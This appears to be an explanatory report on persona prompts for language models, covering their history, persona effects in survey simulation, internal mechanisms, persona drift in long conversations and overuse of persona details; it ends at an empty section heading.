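# Persona prompts for language models and their sensitivity to what the prompt says

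## What a persona prompt is and where it came from

A persona prompt is text in a language model's input that describes the speaker whose words the model is to produce. The description may include details, called persona attributes, such as an age, a job, a hobby, a political value or a record of past answers. In open conversation, persona prompts give a chatbot a particular identity, and applications include counselling, games and teaching (Shin, Lee and Lim, 2026, *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*). Researchers use persona prompts to simulate answers from imagined people, which they then use to pilot surveys, replicate experiments and populate social simulations (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*).

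Take an invented persona with five attributes:

- I am 58 years old.
- I work as a hospital nurse.
- I go to church every Sunday.
- I grow my own vegetables.
- I cannot stand spicy food.

We will call this speaker Ruth, although the name is not in the prompt. Churchgoing and spicy food are stated topics because the prompt gives direct information about them. Assisted dying is an unstated topic because no sentence in the prompt deals with it, even though a person's churchgoing is some guide to their opinion on it.

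### The description as a condition on the output

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one token on the basis of those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Write *P* for the persona attributes, *H* for the conversation so far, *u* for the other speaker's last utterance (or the survey question), and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ for the tokens of the reply. The probability of the whole reply is then a product:

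$$p(y \mid P, H, u) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid P, H, u, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The persona appears in every factor, so it can influence every token. Deleting *P* from the formula gives the probability of the same reply with no persona, and the prompt matters only to the extent that the two probabilities differ. Ruth's prompt should make "tomatoes" more probable after "This weekend I planted". The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

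Survey questions with fixed options make the condition easy to measure because the reply can be a single token, such as A or B. A researcher can read that token's probability directly instead of collecting hundreds of replies. Zhou and colleagues use this method.

A base model has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on example prompts paired with the replies the developer wants. Preference training then makes the replies that judges prefer more probable than the ones they reject. After these later stages, models usually have a default character, typically a helpful assistant, which they use when no persona is given. A system prompt is text that a developer places ahead of the conversation, and it often includes the persona prompt.

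### From speaker vectors to written sentences

The first neural models of conversation had no persona, so their answers about themselves could contradict each other. In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) trained one on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation and asked it in three different ways where it lived. The answers were Los Angeles, Madrid and England. Each was plausible for someone on Twitter, but the training data came from many people and the input didn't specify which of them was speaking.

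Their remedy was to give each of 74,003 Twitter users a vector, which is a list of numbers. The network received the speaker's vector at every step of a reply, so it computed the probability of a response given both the message and the speaker. Nobody labelled the users by age or country. Training adjusted the vectors along with the rest of the network, and users who wrote alike ended up with similar vectors. If one British-sounding user had said where they lived, that answer could inform the reply generated for another who had never been asked. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, fell from 47.2 to 42.2.

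A learned vector requires a supply of the speaker's own words (each user in the dataset had taken part in at least 60 exchanges), and nobody can read it or write a new one by hand. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) replaced the vector with plain sentences in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*. They paid crowdworkers to write 1,155 personas of at least five short first-person sentences each. One sample persona was a vegetarian who liked swimming, had a father who once worked for Ford, and had just started a job in advertising design. Other crowdworkers then took on these personas in pairs and tried to get to know each other. Their conversations became PersonaChat, a dataset of 10,907 dialogues that researchers still use.

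Written descriptions did not work well at first. When Zhang and colleagues put the persona sentences before the dialogue in the input to a standard network of the time, perplexity worsened slightly, from 38.08 to 40.53. A network with a separate memory for the persona, which gave more weight to the sentences that mattered for the current step, lowered it to 34.54. Most of that gain disappeared with reworded personas that shared few words with the originals. Perplexity was then 38.21, about the same as with no persona, so much of the apparent use of the persona was probably word matching.

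The modern format appeared a year later in *TransferTransfo* (Wolf, Sanh and colleagues, 2019), which joined the speaker's persona sentences and the last few utterances into one input sequence. The model was built on GPT, an early language model already trained on thousands of books. Its perplexity on a held-out PersonaChat test set was 16.28, compared with 29.8 for a baseline network. It still needed further training on PersonaChat and special markers to tell persona sentences apart from dialogue.

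Soon afterwards that training became optional. *Few-Shot Bot* (Madotto, Lin and colleagues, 2021) put the persona sentences and six example dialogues in the prompt of GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, without further training. GPT-J's replies overlapped with the real human replies about as much as those of two chatbots trained on the full dataset (18.7 against 18.4 on a word-overlap score), though the best trained system reached 21.7. Survey researchers did the same. *Out of One, Many* (2022) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, first-person backstories that listed a respondent's demographics, and then asked it survey questions. The paper calls generating a whole virtual population this way "silicon sampling". Later models followed instructions well enough that a description alone was sufficient, without example dialogues.

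### Why the complaint reversed

Until about 2021, the usual complaint was that the persona had too little influence. Researchers counted persona contradictions, which *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018) defines as utterances that contradict some part of the speaker's persona. In *Will I Sound Like Me?*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2020) tested three of the best PersonaChat models at the time, including Blender, then the leading open-domain chatbot. For each of 542 dialogues, a model ranked 31 candidate replies: the real one, ten that agreed with the persona, ten neutral ones and ten that contradicted it. A contradicting reply came first between 42% and 47% of the time, compared with the 32% expected from random ranking. An agreeing reply came first between 26% and 28% of the time.

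The likely reason is that contradictions often look like the persona. A reply about brown hair uses nearly the same words as a persona sentence about blonde hair. In the 2020 study, the contradicting replies were closer to the persona in wording than the real replies were, but further from it in meaning. The models also predicted the contradicting words much more easily than the correct ones, with an average perplexity of 106.7 against 280.1. The study concluded that they were behaving "more as a plain language model", producing what people commonly write and giving little weight to the description. *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (2019) attributes the problem partly to the training objective, which rewarded a model for predicting human replies but not for consistency. Shin and colleagues add that the available persona datasets were too small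 and too uniform.

Larger models and instruction training removed most of these causes, but newer models tend to have the opposite problem. *PANDA* (Kim, Koo and Lim, 2024) reports that earlier models often left the persona unused, while newer ones bring up attributes unrelated to the conversation, or too many at once, which is known as overuse. Evaluation was slow to adjust. Many existing scores measured how much of the persona a reply contained, which made sense when models usually left it out, but a reply that crams in all five of Ruth's attributes also scores very well.

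In an early trial for PersonaChat, human crowdworkers also talked too much about their own assigned personas, so the researchers added an instruction to ask questions as well as answer them.

### Forms of description

The same person can enter a prompt in several forms, and studies that all speak of "personas" may be testing quite different texts.

| Form | What it could look like for Ruth |
|---|---|
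| Attribute sentences | I am 58 years old. I work as a hospital nurse. I go to church every Sunday. |
| Demographic list | Age: 58. Occupation: nurse. Religious attendance: weekly. |
| Past survey answers | How often do you attend religious services? Every week. How is your health? Good. (And so on, for dozens of questions.) |
| Biography | You are Ruth, and you have worked on the same ward for thirty years. On Sundays you drive your mother to church. |

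The shortest description is a single label, such as a country. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a simulation of the European Social Survey in which adding only the respondent's country raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Attribute sentences can cover almost anything. The taxonomy in *PANDA* sorts them into 14 kinds, from food preferences and family to possessions and beliefs. A demographic list holds only what a survey or census usually records, so it would leave out Ruth's vegetables and her dislike of spicy food.

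A persona prompt can consist of a real respondent's past answers. The advantage is that every item in the prompt is something the person reported. A simulated respondent built from one person's data and tested against that person's own answers is called a digital twin.

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compares a bare list of sex, age, education and income with a biography of 120 to 150 words that a language model writes from the same four facts. The model is instructed to include a name, a personality, hobbies, a most memorable experience and a life goal. The biography reads much more like a person than the list does, but the model invented nearly everything it adds. Once in the prompt, each invented detail can affect the answers just as a true one would.

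Language models now generate personas in large numbers. *PersonaEval* (2026) describes the shift from small handwritten sets such as PersonaChat to large synthetic ones. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) cites the example of PersonaHub, which derives its personas from web text. The same paper says persona prompting has also begun to influence how language models are developed.

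### Describing the speaker and describing the user

A prompt can also describe the user. If it describes a user who cannot stand spicy food, a good assistant suggests a mild curry, whereas a model told to play a speaker with that dislike should turn down a spicy one. Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, call it personalization when the persona belongs to the user and role-playing when it belongs to the model. Personalization draws on somewhat different material. Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization of Large Language Models*, list documents the user has written, fixed attributes, interaction histories and preferences. In this report, "persona prompt" refers only to a description of the speaker.

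Early dialogue research focused mostly on the speaker's persona, as *Partner Matters!* (2021) observes, though some systems also received the partner's. In the original PersonaChat experiments, the partner's persona helped prediction less than the speaker's own. The researchers attributed this to most crowdworkers talking mainly about themselves.

### Three questions for Ruth

The usual standard for simulated respondents is algorithmic fidelity, a term from *Out of One, Many* for the degree to which a model's answers reproduce the patterns of attitudes found in real groups and combinations of groups. The standard concerns groups because a short description never picks out one person. Thousands of people could truthfully say Ruth's five sentences, and they disagree about many things. Over many runs, the answers from a good simulation of Ruth should vary about as much as those people's answers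 do.

The prompt states how often Ruth goes to church, so nearly every run should answer "How often do you go to church?" with "every week". In conversation, Ruth should say so if the subject comes up, but she has no reason to mention her vegetables at the same time.

**Should the law allow doctors to help a terminally ill patient die?** Ruth's description doesn't state her view on this, but it includes an attribute that is correlated with the answer. Suppose that 30% of all adults say no, and that 55% of people who fit her description do (both figures are invented). In a good simulation, the answer is no in about 55% of runs. If it is no in 30%, the persona has had no effect. If it is no in 95%, the model has exaggerated the tendency, and a researcher would conclude that people like Ruth are almost unanimous. A simulation therefore has to get the size of the difference right as well as its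 direction. *PersonaEval* cites a large set of replications in which language models recovered 73% to 81% of the main effects found in human experiments, but with inflated effect sizes.

A model can also omit a topic that correlates with the persona's details. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) compared real and simulated participants talking about changing their health behaviour. Most of the real participants brought up retirement, but the simulated ones did not, although it was easy to infer from their ages and illnesses.

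**On a train, do you prefer a window seat or an aisle seat?** None of the five attributes gives much reason to expect either answer. The simulated answers should split roughly as they do among people in general, even if the model's default character may choose the window almost every time. Ruth might explain her choice by mentioning the view or the legroom, but an answer that begins "As a nurse and a churchgoer" would be a sign that the simulation had gone wrong.

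## How one stated attribute changes a model's answer

Suppose we changed one line of Ruth's prompt to say that she never goes to church and kept the rest the same. Any change in the probabilities of her answers would come from that line, and is called a persona effect. In a September 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues measured many thousands of persona effects to find out how well a measurement in one setting predicts what happens in another.

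Their unit is the log odds. The odds of answer A are its probability divided by the probability of answer B, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. For a question *q* and a persona prompt *P*:

$$z(q,P) = \log p(A \mid q,P) - \log p(B \mid q,P)$$

The persona effect *d* is the difference in log odds between two prompts, *P*₁ and *P*₂, that differ in one attribute only:

$$d = z(q,P_1) - z(q,P_2)$$

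In the question about assisted dying, answer A is "yes". Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 when Ruth never goes to church and 0.4 when she goes every Sunday (both figures are invented). The log odds are log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, so the persona effect is about 1.25. The odds of a "yes" are therefore 3.5 times as high when Ruth never goes to church.

Subtracting the probabilities would be simpler, but a given effect changes them less near 0 and 1. If the model already said "yes" with a probability of 0.9, the same effect of 1.25 would raise it only to 0.97. Log odds also make it easy to recognise a model that has simply become more confident about everything, because all its persona effects grow by the same factor.

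### What training does to persona effects

Zhou and colleagues tested 57 attributes, from age, gender and country to sleep quality, risk tolerance and favourite pastime. They wrote these as 287 short statements, such as "You use a wheelchair for mobility". Each prompt contained four worked examples, followed by one statement, a situation and two options. Some questions asked for an opinion, some for a decision, such as joining a neighbourhood clean-up or visiting an exhibition, and some for a judgement of another person's behaviour.

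The models were seven openly available pairs, each consisting of a base model and a version with further training, from the Llama-3.1, OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Tülu-3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. All have 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of late 2026.

For each attribute and question, the researchers compared the effect in the base model, *x*, with the effect after training, *y*. They call the multiplier that links the two a gain. If the churchgoing line moves the base model's answer by 0.5 and the trained model's by 1.5, the gain is 3. The simplest theory of training is shared scaling, in which one gain *g* applies to every attribute and every question:

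$$\hat{y} = g\,x$$

The rival theory has a separate gain for each combination of attribute and question type, or 57 × 3 = 171 gains. With so many adjustable numbers, it is bound to match the questions it is fitted on at least as well as the other theory does. The researchers therefore fitted both theories on 181 questions and compared their predictions on 45 new ones.

Training multiplied the average size of a persona effect by between 0.76 and 4.96, depending on the pair. In Qwen2.5, the root-mean-square effect rose from 1.17 to 5.97 log odds. An effect of 5.97 is enough to move an answer's probability from 5% to 95%. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations, but it weakened the effect of gender for all three types of question. Perhaps the training examples discouraged answers that depended on gender, although the study did not look for causes.

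Separate gains predicted the new questions better than shared scaling in six of the seven pairs. The advantage was statistically secure only in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, and it held in every further check only in OLMo-3. Those checks included a chat format, reversed answer options and questions by an independent writer. Even in OLMo-3 the advantage was small, with the typical prediction error falling from 1.054 to 1.010 log odds, so a single shared multiplier captured most of what could be predicted.

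Three of the model families have checkpoints from the middle of training, which show when the uneven changes happened. Scaling all persona effects by one shared factor left 63% to 97% of the error from assuming no change during supervised fine-tuning, but only 22% to 31% during the preference training that followed. In OLMo-3, the two stages changed persona effects by similar amounts overall. Fine-tuning altered which attributes mattered most, while preference training mainly amplified the existing pattern.

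### Reusing a measurement elsewhere

Zhou and colleagues tested whether persona effects measured in one model can be used to predict those in another. They took the gains from one of their seven pairs, adjusted their overall strength with a single number, and used them to predict the effects of training in another pair, covering all 42 possible directions. These predictions were worse than those from shared scaling in 40 directions, and clearly worse in 29. Adding a second adjustable number, which could reduce the influence of the first pair's pattern, removed the clear losses but gave almost no improvement over shared scaling.

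Using another trained model's persona effects directly, without a base model, was not much better. After rescaling, one trained model's effects accounted for a median of 47% of the squared size of another's, while that other model's own base model accounted for 62% to 79%.

Rewording a persona prompt can change how strongly its attributes affect a model's answers. The researchers reworded the prompt to describe the persona in the third person, then predicted the new effects from the old ones. In OLMo-3, the old effects accounted for 70% of the squared size of the new ones. Multiplying them all by one factor did not help, but fitting new multipliers for each attribute and question type raised the figure to 75%. In Qwen3, the old effects accounted for only 28%, but a single factor raised that to 81%, so the new wording had mostly changed the strength of all the effects together. In all six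 models tested, fitting new multipliers predicted the new effects better than leaving the old effects unchanged, which is consistent with other comparisons of prompt formats.

Other changes did less damage. Gains often remained useful when the researchers replaced only the four worked examples. In a separate test of 16 psychological and value attributes, gains also carried over between five country contexts in all five models.

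Two sets of gains can look alike even when one can't replace the other. For example, one wording might give churchgoing a gain of 1.1 and gardening 0.9, while another gives them 0.9 and 1.1. The two sets correlate at 0.98 if the average gain isn't subtracted first, even though the attribute that training strengthened more is different in each. In the real data, correlations between wordings fell from between 0.97 and 0.99 to between 0.15 and 0.63 once the researchers subtracted the average.

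All these effects come from prompts with a single persona statement. Zhou and colleagues also placed traits inside long synthetic profiles, in prompts of up to 3,836 tokens. In the base models, a trait in a profile had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. At that rate, the 1.25 in the churchgoing example would shrink to between 0.03 and 0.13. The experiment doesn't show whether the other details changed what the trait meant or the trait had less influence in a longer text. In the base version of Qwen2.5, the rounding error from a common low-precision number format was larger than these effects, so the researchers reran that model at higher precision.

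Even one extra attribute can affect a model's answer. The team paired a country (the United States or India) with a preference that was either relevant or irrelevant to the question. In the base version of Qwen2.5, the country had about the same influence in both cases. After training, it had about half as much influence alongside a relevant preference as alongside an irrelevant one. Training also lowered this ratio in Tülu-3 and Qwen3, but raised it in Qwen3.5.

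### A stronger response is not a closer fit to people

A large persona effect shows that the model used the attribute, but not that it used it correctly. To check this, Zhou and colleagues used OpinionQA, a collection of US opinion surveys with answers for each demographic group. They added the Mistral family and compared two ways of choosing between checkpoints of the same model. One picks the checkpoint whose answers vary most with the persona, and the other picks the one that best matches human answers on a set of practice questions.

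In six of eight comparisons, the more responsive checkpoint was the worse simulator on new questions. The extra error reached 1.41 nats, a unit of prediction error, in Qwen2.5. A constant 50/50 guess on a two-option question scores 0.693 nats, so the more responsive version of Qwen2.5 did far worse than guessing. The more responsive checkpoint was also the trained one every time, so the comparison can't separate responsiveness from the other effects of training.

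Much of this error was overconfidence, which temperature calibration can correct. The method divides all of a model's log odds by one number, chosen to fit human answers. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 98% for one group and 88% for another. Dividing the log odds by 4 turns these into 73% and 62%. In the survey tests, calibration reduced the extra error from choosing the more responsive checkpoint to at most 0.005 nats. Calibrating on human answers to 32 questions worked nearly as well as using answers to 84.

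However, dividing by a positive number never changes which group scores higher, so it can't correct a model that has the groups the wrong way round. Zhou and colleagues split the human respondents in two and used one half to find 141 clear differences between groups defined by religious attendance, marital status, living in a metropolitan area, or volunteering. The other half of the respondents showed the same direction in 95% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

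| Model family | Directions correct, base model | Directions correct, trained model | Share of the gap to human answers closed after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 54% | 70% | 27% |
| Mistral | 63% | 67% | 17% |
| OLMo-3 | 60% | 57% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 | 64% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen3 | 70% | 70% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5 | 63% | 61% | 27% |
| Tülu-3 | 54% | 61% | 29% |

The last column places each trained model on a scale from a 50/50 guess (0%) to a perfect match with the human distributions (100%). Persona prompts still helped a little. In the four model families with a reported comparison, including the group attribute improved calibrated predictions by 0.006 to 0.015 nats. The base models were about as poor at group directions as the trained ones, so training did not create this part of the misfit. Only Llama-3.1 changed clearly with training, and it improved.

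These results come from small models that had to choose between two options, and the probability of a first token can differ from what a model would write at length. The results do not directly estimate how much a stated attribute would change a frontier model's answers in open conversation.

### From the description to the words

Persona effects are differences between outputs. Other researchers have studied what happens inside the model between receiving "I go to church every Sunday" and producing an answer. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has a list of numbers, called activations. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Between the attention steps, multi-layer perceptrons transform each token's activations separately.

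*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) examined how an assigned persona affects a model's performance on a task with objectively correct answers. Activation patching means copying some activations from one run of the model into another and checking whether the output changes. In the early layers, the multi-layer perceptrons turned the persona words into richer representations of their meaning, which attention heads in the middle layers then used to shape the answer.

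*Tracing the Persona Circuit*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a similar sequence in role-playing. The model first gathers clues about the requested character, then combines them into a stable intention about how that character should behave, and finally turns the intention into words. For Ruth, the clues would be her five sentences, and the second step would combine them into something closer to a whole person.

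A small part of the model may handle the later steps. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified just three attention heads that govern persona and style. They were looking for a better place to apply a steering vector, a direction in the activations that researchers add or subtract to change a model's behaviour. Researchers usually apply it to the main stream of activations that runs through all the layers, but this often makes the text less coherent. Izawa and colleagues suspect the reason is that it disturbs much more than the persona.

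In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers told Claude Haiku 3.5 that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know, that this sounded like a problem for grown-ups, and that it would rather play with blocks. With no persona, or when told it was a graduate student, the same model correctly answered 3√3.

The researchers traced the reply with an attribution graph, a map of the internal features that contributed to an output. A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. "Preschool student" activated features for children of preschool age, although the prompt contained neither an age nor the word "child". These activated features for speaking as a child, which made "I don't know" more likely. When the researchers removed the persona and strengthened the first of the child-related features,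 the model answered a question about its age with "I'm 5 years old!"

The simulated child was not very realistic, though, since it correctly answered when asked for the square root of 25. A feature for problems that are hard to solve was active for 27 but not for 25, and the refusal depended on both that feature and the childlike ones. The model had inferred an age and a way of talking, but what the simulated child couldn't do depended partly on how hard the problem was. Anthropic presents this analysis of one prompt as preliminary, comparable to a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

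### Why a persona fades in long conversations

A persona that works in the first reply often weakens later. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) measured this in much newer models than those above: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with frequent or occasional ADHD symptoms who tells a friend, played by DeepSeek V4 Flash, about the school day. After every four turns, all four models rated the latest exchange on 18 symptoms without seeing the persona prompt, giving a total score from 0 to 54.

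Over 28 turns, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 if the researchers did nothing. They then tried several ways of reminding the model in mid-conversation:

| What the model received during the conversation | First score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| A two-sentence reminder of the persona, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| The whole persona prompt again, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 |
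| New instructions about the symptoms that had faded, when needed | 26.6 | 18.9 |

A separate model wrote the new instructions in the last row after comparing the latest ratings with the first ones. The same symptom list was used to guide these instructions and to measure their success, so they may partly have taught the model to do well on the list. Sending the ordinary reminders only when the score had changed, instead of on a fixed schedule, made no clear difference overall.

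One proposed explanation is attention decay. The persona prompt is a fixed block of text at the start, so it receives a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. The effect of repeating the prompt fits this explanation. After each repeat of the full persona, the score held steady until the next rating, rising by 0.8 points on average. It fell by about 5 points over the other intervals, although these include the steep drop at the start.

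Lost attention probably doesn't fully explain persona drift. Leins and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models still described themselves in line with the persona when asked directly, even as their spontaneous behaviour drifted from it. *Tracing the Persona Circuit* offers a reason: in many cases of drift, the model still represents the requested character, but too weakly to overcome the default one. Strengthening the character signal during generation, without retraining, improved consistency in long conversations and largely preserved general reasoning.

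Researchers can locate the default character in a model's activations too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) mapped 240 character traits by prompting a model to show each trait and then to suppress it, and subtracting the average activations of the second set of replies from those of the first. It also identified a direction associated with the default assistant. According to Anthropic's summary, this direction looked very similar in base models, where it was already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. Later training therefore seems to build on a kind of speaker the model had already learned, which may help explain why the default is so hard to displace.

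The simulated student may have stayed realistic even as its scores fell, since a real student might also show fewer symptoms after the first few minutes of a chat. Leins and colleagues had no human conversations for comparison. The study covers only one kind of persona, and the models that played the student also did the rating.

### The persona prompt as evidence about a speaker

The inference from "preschool student" to a five-year-old suggests a general account of persona prompts. A model can predict text by many people more easily if it infers what sort of person is writing, because a nurse and a teenager will continue the same sentence differently. On this account, the model uses the persona sentences as evidence about the writer and answers as the kind of person who would best fit them.

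*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a detective who hears a suspect's age, gender and occupation and infers the rest from long experience with people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the idea to AI assistants in general. It proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters in the first stage of training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the language model is more like an actor or author than like any one character.

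Probability theory gives this a precise form. Let *c* be a character, *c′* every alternative to it, and *x* the text in the prompt. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then becomes a sum:

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the prior, or how likely the character was before the prompt. The second is the weight of the evidence. Suppose a character starts with a probability of 1%, and each new sentence is five times as likely to come from that character as from anyone else. If the sentences are independent, the probability rises to 5% after one sentence, 20% after two, 56% after three and 86% after four. The behaviour appears to change suddenly even though each sentence adds the same amount to the log odds.

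In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers from a particular character, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning, and measured how often it answered a new question in the same way. As the number of examples grew, the rate rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. Adding a steering vector shifted the whole curve, as if it had changed the model's prior. A formula that combined a prior with the evidence from the examples predicted the model's probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. The formula had to discount the evidence as it accumulated, because each extra example counted for somewhat less than the last.

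If persona descriptions work in the same way, an attribute should affect topics the description doesn't mention, as it did with the preschooler. A sentence that repeats what the others imply should add little, which may be one reason traits have so little effect inside a long profile. The default character would be a strong prior that a description with little detail may not outweigh. The model's own replies would also be evidence, so a few bland answers from Ruth would make the next bland answer more likely. That could contribute to fading, but Leins and colleagues did not test it.

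Models seem to encode the information such inferences need. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared models' internal representations of more than 380 traits with millions of human ratings of fictional characters. Two dimensions, social warmth and intellectual competence, accounted for much of the variation in the models, and the overall structure matched that of the human ratings. But ratings of fictional characters show which traits people expect to find together, and real people combine them less neatly. A model that relies on such expectations would produce the churchgoing nurse that readers imagine. This may be one reason simulated people follow their profiles too closely.

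Other results count against taking the account literally. Zhou and colleagues found that new wording changed both the strength of persona effects and their relative sizes, whereas someone reasoning correctly from evidence would draw much the same conclusions from two wordings of the same facts. Models also got the direction of group differences right only 57% to 70% of the time, far less often than correct reasoning from accurate knowledge would.

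The formal test is also narrower than the theory. Bigelow and colleagues tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, prompted them with example answers instead of descriptions, and framed the task as a choice between one character and everything else. An example answer shows the character's behaviour directly, so the model can continue the pattern without working out anything else about the person. A persona prompt is also partly an instruction, so a model trained to follow instructions may treat a mention of Ruth's vegetables as a request to bring them up.

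## Why models bring up persona details that the conversation does not call for

Suppose a colleague tells Ruth that his train never came this morning. Most people would say something about the train. A model playing Ruth may reply that a nurse mustn't be late, that she picked some beans before work, and that she will pray for a better week. Every detail fits the prompt, but the colleague's remark doesn't call for any of them, so this is overuse. The opposite fault, underuse, is leaving out an attribute that the conversation does call for, such as if the colleague asked Ruth what she did for a living and she said only that she kept busy.

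### A definition and a score

*PANDA*, the 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, set two criteria for overuse of persona attributes. Both come from the philosopher Paul Grice's proposal that people in conversation expect each other to be relevant and to say no more than needed. An attribute is off-topic if it doesn't fit the topic of the other speaker's last utterance. A reply has an excess of quantity if it keeps to that topic but uses too many attributes.

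In the study's main example, the other speaker mentions having three sisters who are all nurses. The model's persona loves cooking, has a mother at home and owns a dog that needs long walks. Mistral-7B first makes a sensible remark about a whole family of nurses, but then brings up cooking for its mother and walking the dog, Rex. ChatGPT talks only about the sisters and the speaker's own nursing studies. On a 0-to-1 scale of overuse, Mistral's reply scores 0.86 and ChatGPT's scores 0.39.

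To calculate the score, GPT-4o first marks which persona attributes appear in the other speaker's utterance and which appear in the reply. It does this three times and the majority decides, which matched human labels 89% of the time. Each attribute belongs to one or more of the 14 topics in the study's taxonomy. For topic *i*, let *a* be the number of mentions in the other speaker's utterance, *b* the number in the reply, and *x* the difference *b* − *a*. The topic's score is:

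$$s_i = \frac{b_i}{\varepsilon + a_i}\,\log w_i, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases}(x_i+1)\,e & \text{if } b_i > a_i > 0 \text{ (excess of quantity)}\\ e^{\,x_i+1} & \text{if } a_i = 0 \text{ and } b_i > 0 \text{ (off-topic)}\\ e & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here ε is a very small number that prevents division by zero. The final score takes the average over all topics that occur in either text, *s̄*, and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

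$$\text{overuse} = \frac{\bar{s}}{1+\bar{s}}$$

Suppose the other speaker mentions one hobby and the reply mentions two. Then *x* is 1, log(2*e*) is 1.69, and the topic's score is 2 × 1.69 = 3.39. The overuse score is 3.39/4.39, or 0.77. If the reply mentions only one hobby, the topic's score is 1 and the overuse score is 0.5. A reply that matches the other speaker perfectly therefore scores 0.5. The score cannot detect underuse, because a reply that uses no attributes scores 0 even if the other speaker has just asked about one.

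In the off-topic case, the score depends heavily on ε. The smaller ε is, the closer a single stray detail brings the score to 1, and the less the score can differ between one stray detail and five.

Kim and colleagues tested four models, all small or old by late-2026 standards. Gemma-7B averaged 0.612, ChatGPT (a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5) 0.684, Llama 3 8B 0.763 and Mistral-7B 0.773. Most of the overuse was off-topic. All of Mistral's mentions of friends were overuse, as were 96% of its mentions of future plans and 74% of its mentions of hobbies. Overuse rose when the researchers deleted the earlier conversation and fell as they included more of it. Perhaps models rely more on the persona when they have little else to talk about.

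### Adding irrelevant details to the prompt

A high average doesn't show whether a model makes any attempt to select. In their September 2026 study, Shin and colleagues looked for selection directly. If a model used only the attributes that fitted the conversation, adding irrelevant ones to the prompt should make almost no difference to its replies. They compared four inputs:

| Input | Persona in the prompt | Ruth, when someone asks about her garden |
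|---|---|---|
| No | None | Nothing |
| Match | Only attributes on the topic of the last utterance | Vegetables |
| +Noise | The same, plus one attribute on another topic | Vegetables and church |
| All | The whole persona | All five sentences |

They also classed the other speaker's utterances as persona-relevant if they share a topic with at least one attribute, as a question about gardening does for Ruth, and as persona-irrelevant if they share a topic with none, like the remark about the train. For a persona-irrelevant utterance, Match would be an empty persona, so only the other three inputs apply, and +Noise contains a single irrelevant attribute.

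The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, DeepSeek's 7B chat model and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025 and is the newest of the four. The researchers used PersonaChat and a second dataset, MBTI-S2Conv, which has longer, more descriptive personas and asks the model to comfort someone with a problem. These are the average overuse scores:

| Dataset and type of utterance | No | Match | +Noise | All |
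|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat, irrelevant | 0.598 | – | 0.822 | 0.898 |
| PersonaChat, relevant | 0.666 | 0.753 | 0.817 | 0.859 |
| MBTI-S2Conv, irrelevant | 0.344 | – | 0.527 | 0.616 |
| MBTI-S2Conv, relevant | 0.858 | 0.866 | 0.878 | 0.890 |

Overuse rose with each addition to the persona. On PersonaChat utterances unrelated to the persona, adding one irrelevant attribute produced about three quarters of the total increase, although the overuse score has less room to rise as it approaches 1. GPT-4.1 did no better than the small models. Its score rose from 0.661 with no persona to 0.938 with the full persona, and its average reply grew from 49 tokens to 64. The pattern was the same when the models were also given the other speaker's persona.

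A model with no persona can still overuse one, because the earlier conversation is still in the prompt and often contains persona facts. If Ruth mentioned her hospital three turns ago, the model can return to it without having seen her description. Of 2,100 replies that Llama 3.1 wrote with no persona, only 504 contained no persona information. The evidence that models fail to select which persona details to use is therefore the rise from 0.598 to 0.898, and the level of 0.898 means little on its own. These scores also can't be compared with those in *PANDA*, because Shin and colleagues gave each utterance a single topic, which makes more of a reply count as excess.

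### Why older measures missed it

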